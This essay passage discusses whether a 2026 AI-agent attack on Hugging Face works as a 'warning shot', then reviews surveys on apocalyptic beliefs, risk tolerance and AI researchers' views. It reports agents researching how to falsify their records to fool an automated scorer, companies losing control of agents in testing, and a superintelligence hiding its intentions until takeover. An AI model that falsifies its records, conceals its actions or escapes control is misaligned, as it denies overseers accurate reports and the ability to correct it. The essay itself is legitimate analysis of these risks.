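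California acted without waiting for a new law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and sued it under existing rules on unfair business practices and public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). On that view, the attack was more the result of one company's carelessness than a warning about AI in general. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both could be right. Anthropic checked its own records after the break-in and found three similar incidents, but OpenAI had left its monitors off.

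In the 2022 discussion of Soares's essay, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, said he hoped warning shots would change AI companies that already took the risk seriously, and that he expected little from governments. So far the events of 2026 fit that expectation fairly well.

Two other participants gave numbers. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 per cent, the chance that it would shift effort towards safety at about 80 per cent, and the chance that this would be enough at about 70 per cent. Eli Lifland thought a warning shot 75 per cent likely. He gave a 50 per cent chance that the safety community would have a good plan, 35 per cent that it could get the plan carried out, and 5 per cent that the plan would make the difference between doom and a good future. Multiplying each set of figures gives less than 5.6 per cent for Larsen and about 0.7 per cent for Lifland.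 If the July break-in counts as the warning shot, both men's first figures become 100 per cent and the results rise to about 56 per cent and 0.9 per cent. Most of the remaining gap comes from their estimates of whether a good response would be enough, although they were not estimating quite the same thing.

### Why a warning can fail

People can get used to repeated incidents. NASA engineers had seen foam strike the space shuttle on many flights before a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Elmore expects most AI disasters to lead to confusion or to people treating the harm as normal. She imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, the public has lost interest. She thinks a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean and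 what to do about it.

Even a clear disaster might not persuade sceptics that AI could end humanity. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics expected to raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But sceptics could want rules to prevent another 100,000 deaths without believing that AI could cause extinction.

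Reforms can also address the wrong danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. Shocks have sped up dangerous competition before. According to *Warning shots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Congress spent heavily on science and education after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. If Chinese agents had broken into an American company in July 2026, Congress might have responded by trying to speed up AI development.

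The most worrying possibility is that the first serious AI failure will leave no chance to learn from it. Engineers could redesign Soviet reactors after Chernobyl because most of the country was unharmed. A superintelligence that wanted to take over would have good reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* therefore predicts that any warning shot will come from a much weaker AI, which makes it easier for people to draw the wrong lesson.

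Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, fears that the July break-in may be the last clear warning. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra explains that the agents were researching ways to falsify their own records, but to deceive an automatic scorer rather than human investigators. Future agents could conceal their actions better. Cotra writes that the attack "feels like" more than half the distance from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. No one can measure that distance, but the argument about concealment doesn't depend on it.

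According to The Real AI's essay, this danger might lead governments to act without a disaster. Politicians could often wait for other accidents to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A commenter objected that most people need a visceral experience, rather than an abstract prediction, to change their minds, but thought a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

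### Preparing for a crisis without wanting one

People can prepare for an AI disaster without wanting one, just as hospitals rehearse for train crashes. A commenter on Elmore's essay suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when politicians are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Campaigners could draft proposals and get to know officials in advance. Elmore agreed with these suggestions but insisted that the slow work of persuasion has to come first. Research on focusing events supports both views. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* likewise notes that the policies adopted at such moments are often the ones that are ready and look easy.

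Preparing for a disaster carries a temptation, because someone whose plan can succeed only after a disaster has something to gain from one. They may exaggerate small incidents until people stop believing warnings. The important question is whether they would still prevent the disaster if they could.

METR has proposed a way to learn from failures before they become disasters. It wants AI companies to record incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The nuclear industry adopted a similar idea after the Three Mile Island accident, too late for lessons from the earlier Davis-Besse incident to help prevent it. METR's proposal can work only if companies report what they find. California alleges that OpenAI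 acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27.

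## Survey evidence on end-of-world beliefs and tolerance of risk

Psychologists can use questionnaires to compare believers with unbelievers who face the same danger, which historians can rarely do, but they learn only what people say they would accept. The most thorough attempt so far is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, which Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in March 2026. They found that Americans who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more willing to tolerate global risks. Surprisingly, these people also gave more support to drastic action against those risks.

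### Five dimensions of belief

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether people thought the end was near, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). Billet's team thought this was too crude, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others have waited passively. They developed a 25-item questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. They had registered their hypothesis and analysis plan in advance.

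The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order" (quoted in Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

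The table shows how each dimension of belief related to the three answers. A dash means the study's published summaries do not give the direction of the relationship.

| Dimension | What it measures | Risk perception | Risk tolerance | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Higher | – | Higher |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Higher | – | Higher |
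| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | – | – | Lower |
| Personal control | How much influence the person has over it | – | Higher | Higher |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will ultimately be good or bad | – | Higher | Higher |

Emotional valence comes closest to a redemptive catastrophe narrative but covers only part of one, because people can think the end will turn out well without thinking that the world had to be ruined first. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others a comet destroying the Earth.

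Muslims had the highest average of any group on all five dimensions. Among Christians, evangelicals scored highest on closeness, divine causation and a positive view of the end. Nonreligious people scored very low on divine causation and did not view the end positively, but they agreed with the other groups that humans could cause a catastrophe. If AI developers resemble other nonreligious Americans, few will see the end of the world as good, though the scale's questions may not detect a hope that machines will inherit the Earth.

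### How strong the relationships were

According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in risk perception and 16 per cent of the variation in risk tolerance. StudyFinds gives no such figure for extreme action or for any single dimension.

Explaining 15 per cent of the variation in risk tolerance is a substantial result for a survey of attitudes, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39. But beliefs about the end of the world are still a poor guide to any one person's tolerance. Predictions based on them would have a typical error only about 8 per cent smaller than if you guessed that everybody had the average tolerance.

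Political conservatism explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, according to Felton's quotation from the paper. StudyFinds contrasts this figure with the results above, but it doesn't show that the beliefs predict attitudes to risk better than politics does. Better evidence is that the beliefs remained among the strongest predictors of those attitudes when the researchers included politics, worldview, personal experience and community norms in the same analysis.

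### Why people who welcome the end would fight it

The threshold model predicts the result on tolerance, because a person who expects a wonderful world after a collapse has a high Vr and so has less to fear from the collapse. Billet gave DW a similar explanation. He said that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. He described this as a way of coping with uncertainty, and people can cope this way without wanting to take more risk.

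The result on extreme action is harder to explain. The researchers called it puzzling, and found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained it. The simplest of several other possible explanations is that one of the three "extreme actions", overthrowing the government and social order, is itself a collapse. Somebody who wants the present order to fall might support the overthrow whatever problem the questionnaire gave as the reason. If so, people with a positive view of the end should be more likely than others to support the overthrow, but no more likely to support spending 10 per cent of GDP. The researchers have put supplementary data online, so it may be possible to check this without a new survey.

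Believers may also see no conflict, because the end they welcome is a different event from the risk they rated. A Christian who looks forward to the return of Christ has no reason to welcome a debt crisis or a pandemic, and preventing either would not delay Christ's return. Someone who feels personally responsible for how history turns out may be especially willing to act against such risks.

The people who tolerate more risk and the people who support extreme action may also be different people. Suppose that of every 100 people who dread the end, 20 are highly tolerant of risk and a different 20 support extreme action. Of every 100 who welcome it, 30 are highly tolerant of risk and a different 30 support extreme action. A positive view of the end would then be associated with both attitudes, even though nobody held both. Checking this would require data on how closely risk tolerance and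 support for extreme action are related among people who welcome the end.

Finally, some people tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content, which could raise their scores on belief, tolerance of risk and support for action together. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because belief in divine causation went with less support for action.

The overthrow item matters most for AI. If it produced the result, people who welcome the end support drastic measures partly because they want the upheaval, so their support is not evidence that they would help prevent a catastrophe. If the second explanation is right, people can be hopeful about the end and still take real dangers seriously.

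### What the study can say about AI

About 280 of the 1,409 participants judged technological risk, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. Someone willing to tolerate more false stories online may be unwilling to accept a chance of human extinction. Neither StudyFinds nor Petrova reports a separate result for this group. Any such result would be imprecise, because with 280 people a measured correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.31.

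The tolerance ratings also have no unit, so they show that one person is more tolerant than another, but not whether either would accept a 1 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The study also cannot show that the beliefs cause the attitudes, since some deeper trait could produce both. The researchers recorded each person's beliefs only once. The sample excluded followers of religions such as Hinduism and Buddhism, many of whom think of time as cyclical. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* adds that the team did not test the link between these beliefs and attitudes to risk in Canada.

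### End-times belief and climate policy

An older finding seems to point the other way. In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce argued that people who expect the Second Coming have less reason to make sacrifices now to protect a distant future they think will never arrive. In a 2007 American survey, they found that believers were roughly 12 percentage points less likely to agree strongly that the government should act on climate change, after controlling for politics and other differences.

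Billet disputes the idea that believers simply care less about the future. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, he said that people who expected the world to end soon gave more support to extreme action. But the two studies' findings may be compatible. Belief in the Second Coming combines the idea that the end may be near with the idea that God controls it. In Billet's results, these ideas had opposite associations with support for extreme action, and a question about the Second Coming cannot separate them. The two studies also asked about different policies, and a person could oppose a tax on petrol while supporting martial law in an emergency.

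Pew Research Center found that 20 per cent of Americans believe Jesus will return after worsening conditions bring humanity to a low point, while only 3 per cent believe he will return after conditions improve. The first belief is close to Wessinger's catastrophic pattern. Only 10 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, but 28.9 per cent of Billet's sample expected the world to end in theirs. Many people who expect an early end therefore probably have something other than Jesus's return in mind.

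Expressing support for drastic measures in a survey takes little effort, whereas taking part in politics takes time and work. Goods and Platt warn on a University of Michigan blog that people with a bleak view of the future who withdraw from politics risk making their own predictions come true. Someone who has withdrawn might still say in a survey that they support martial law.

### The need for chaos

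Political psychologists devised the "need for chaos" scale to study people who share hostile rumours. The single score they gave each person does not distinguish the wish to rebuild from the enjoyment of destruction, the two factors in the German study.

Suppose that four of the items concern rebuilding and three concern enjoyment, each on a scale from 1 to 7. A revolutionary who gives 7 to every rebuilding item and 1 to the rest has an average of 4.4. Someone who feels mildly positive about all seven can have the same average, though only the revolutionary has a clear redemptive motive. Even the rebuilding items vary in how much destruction a person must accept to agree with them. Someone who wants to tear down political institutions may be thinking of a new constitution rather than a disaster that kills most of humanity.

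High scores are rare, so careless or joking answers can badly distort the results. If 2 people in 100 really want chaos, and 3 of the other 98 tick the top boxes without meaning it, most of the high scorers don't want chaos. Researchers studying this group need questions that catch inattentive participants.

The scale could still help explain Billet's results. If a need for chaos explains why people who welcome the end of the world support overthrowing the government, the connection should weaken once researchers control for chaos scores. Billet's controls for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking would not have removed this connection, since someone can want to destroy society without being religious or believing in a conspiracy.

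### How the public judges extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The typical American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. They already wanted society to devote far more resources to prevention, so the 30 per cent threshold does not mean that they would accept any risk below it. They saw extinction as one important problem among several, and reasoned arguments did little to change their minds.

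American voters show a similar gap on AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents expected extinction but left AI off their list, so only about 2 per cent expected extinction and listed AI.

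"Don't care" is a harsh reading of the poll because, with only two choices, a voter who can't pay the rent may name the cost of living and still be afraid of AI. Others may think that voting will not affect what AI companies do. Priorities may also have changed since the poll, which came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the "online panic" in September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes that panic, in which a researcher's resignation brought the experts' estimates of the danger to millions of people. But in an earlier test of messages about AI with 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them.

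Some of these people may not believe what they tell pollsters, at least not in the way they hold the ordinary beliefs they act on. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a poll from May 2012, the year a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended, in which one person in seven worldwide said the end was near. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The essay suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, unlike climate scientists, whose behaviour fits their warnings. A relationship between survey answers may therefore be weaker, or absent, in people's behaviour.

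Belief in life after death might make the end of the world easier to contemplate. PsyPost describes five experiments on people who believe in an immortal soul. In one, with 80 participants, some believers answered questions that prompted them to think about symbolic immortality, or living on through something that outlasts them. They were then less inclined to agree with an article predicting the end of the world. This suggests that believers accept the prediction more easily partly because they could still survive, and that they need it less when they are thinking of another form of survival. But the samples were small, and agreeing that the world will end is different from being willing to risk it.

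Hardly anyone has asked the public directly whether extinction would be bad, whether caused by AI or anything else. ORI's *The End of the World*, an American research project that runs until April 2028, starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even positive about it. It will use nationally representative surveys, which may give the first reliable estimate of how many people hold these views.

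### What AI researchers say about the danger

The views of people in the AI field matter more than the public's, because the public does not decide how AI companies train their models. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of people in the field. It analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. About 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent.

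When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4 per cent mentioned alignment and control, which can include the loss of control that safety researchers fear.

This result looks very different from that of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a survey in which 2,778 researchers were asked for probabilities in October 2023. According to a later summary, roughly 40 per cent of researchers in that series of surveys gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers to forecast extinction assumes they have a special ability to predict it, and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism, but their own question doesn't show how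 likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who gives it a 10 per cent chance may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Neither result shows how much danger the researchers would accept.

Two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues cite come a little nearer to measuring tolerance of risk. In one, 77 per cent of 475 members of a leading AI association put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, while 23 per cent chose AGI. But nobody defined "acceptable", so a researcher who would refuse a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and another who would accept one in ten could both have joined the majority. In the other survey, Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9 per cent of them as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks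 and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Tolerance of risk matters most among ambivalent scientists, since they cannot justify going ahead by saying that AI is safe.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics. He asked them to rate nine statements about AI and say when AGI should be built, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible".

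Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that we could always switch off a badly behaved AI, and they wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and favoured more caution. Those who wanted AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that we can always switch AI off, while those who wanted it never averaged 1.8.

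In Field's sample, people who wanted AGI sooner tended to see less danger in it, as do most supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc). His results give no sign that people in a hurry would accept a larger catastrophe. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who want AGI for other reasons may persuade themselves that it is safe. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four articles, three of which warned about technology. The articles barely shifted anyone's opinions, so the experiment couldn't show whether changing people's view of the danger also changes how soon they want AGI.

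Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63 per cent of his participants knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the danger overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

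Fifty-seven per cent of respondents agreed that some AIs, now or in future, might have welfare that people should care about. Field says this view had little connection with the others he measured. Successionists need that premise, but most people who accept it evidently are not successionists. Field also says that support for it was similar across professions, although safety researchers averaged 4.29 out of 5, about a point more than academics or industry staff. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so that gap could be partly chance.

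All these surveys have a problem with who answers. Fewer than one in ten people replied to O'Donovan and colleagues, and about one in ten to Field. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, while the most powerful models come from a few companies. Surveys of people who already work on safety have the opposite bias. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that researchers worried about present-day AI are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". The fieldwork is also old. Much of what AI can do in late 2026 would have seemed remote to researchers in summer 2024, who might answer differently now.

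Field's nine statements and the risk questions that O'Donovan and colleagues report don't cover what chance of catastrophe a developer would accept or whether AI should replace humanity. The figure for how many people in the industry are successionists is still Critch's estimate, based on conversations.

### The survey that nobody has done

To find out whether believing a redemptive narrative makes AI developers more tolerant of catastrophe, researchers would have to measure both the belief and the tolerance in the same developers. They would also need to distinguish the chance of catastrophe each developer expects from the highest chance that developer would accept.

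| Developer | Chance of catastrophe expected | Highest chance accepted | In favour of going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimist | 1% | 2% | Yes |
| A gambler | 20% | 30% | Yes |
| A worried employee | 20% | 2% | No |

A survey that asked only whether to build superintelligence would group the optimist, who thinks the risk is low, with the gambler, who thinks it is high but accepts it. If the survey asked only for a forecast of the risk, it would group the gambler with the worried employee, who may have stayed in the job to make the work safer. The narrative could explain why the gambler tolerates so much risk, but evidence about the danger might persuade the optimist to stop.

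When researchers ask AI developers how much risk they would accept, they have to specify the alternative. Developers who assume that a rival company will build the same AI anyway may accept a 30 per cent chance of extinction because they think refusing would change nothing. Researchers could ask them to suppose that everyone would obey a decision to wait twenty years. They should also specify the benefits and who would die. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers in theory how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Developers could answer the same question for themselves.

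The questions about belief should cover each part of the narrative separately: whether the present is beyond repair, whether a much better world could come without a collapse, who would inherit that world, and whether human extinction would be acceptable if AI inherited it. A general question about whether the end would be good, like Billet's, would not distinguish a developer who thinks collapse is necessary from one who merely expects people to recover from it.

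Sample size would be a serious difficulty. If 5 per cent of developers are successionists, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them, too few to detect anything but a large difference. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 100, but at the response rates Field and O'Donovan's team got, researchers would have to invite at least 20,000 developers to reach that size. They would probably need AI companies to encourage staff to answer.

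Developers might also be reluctant to admit such a view to anyone connected with their employer. One common remedy is to give half the participants a list of harmless statements, give the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 1.65, about 5 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to reveal their answer to it. But with 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error would typically be around 7 percentage points, which is too large to measure a view that 5 per cent hold. A direct question with a credible promise of anonymity would work better.

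Researchers should compare believers with colleagues who expect the same chance of catastrophe, hold similar amounts of company stock and are equally convinced that AI is inevitable. If the believers still accept a higher risk, the narrative is a plausible cause. An experiment could test this more directly by telling some developers that the AIs left after human extinction would be conscious and happy, and telling others that those AIs would feel nothing. If the first group accepts a much higher chance of extinction, the prospect of worthy successors is raising their tolerance of risk.

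Developers can state a limit on the risk they would accept without ever acting on it, so researchers should also ask about conduct, such as whether a developer has ever argued for delaying a model, turned down work as too dangerous, or signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI. Surveying the same developers every year would also test Kulveit's explanation of successionism.
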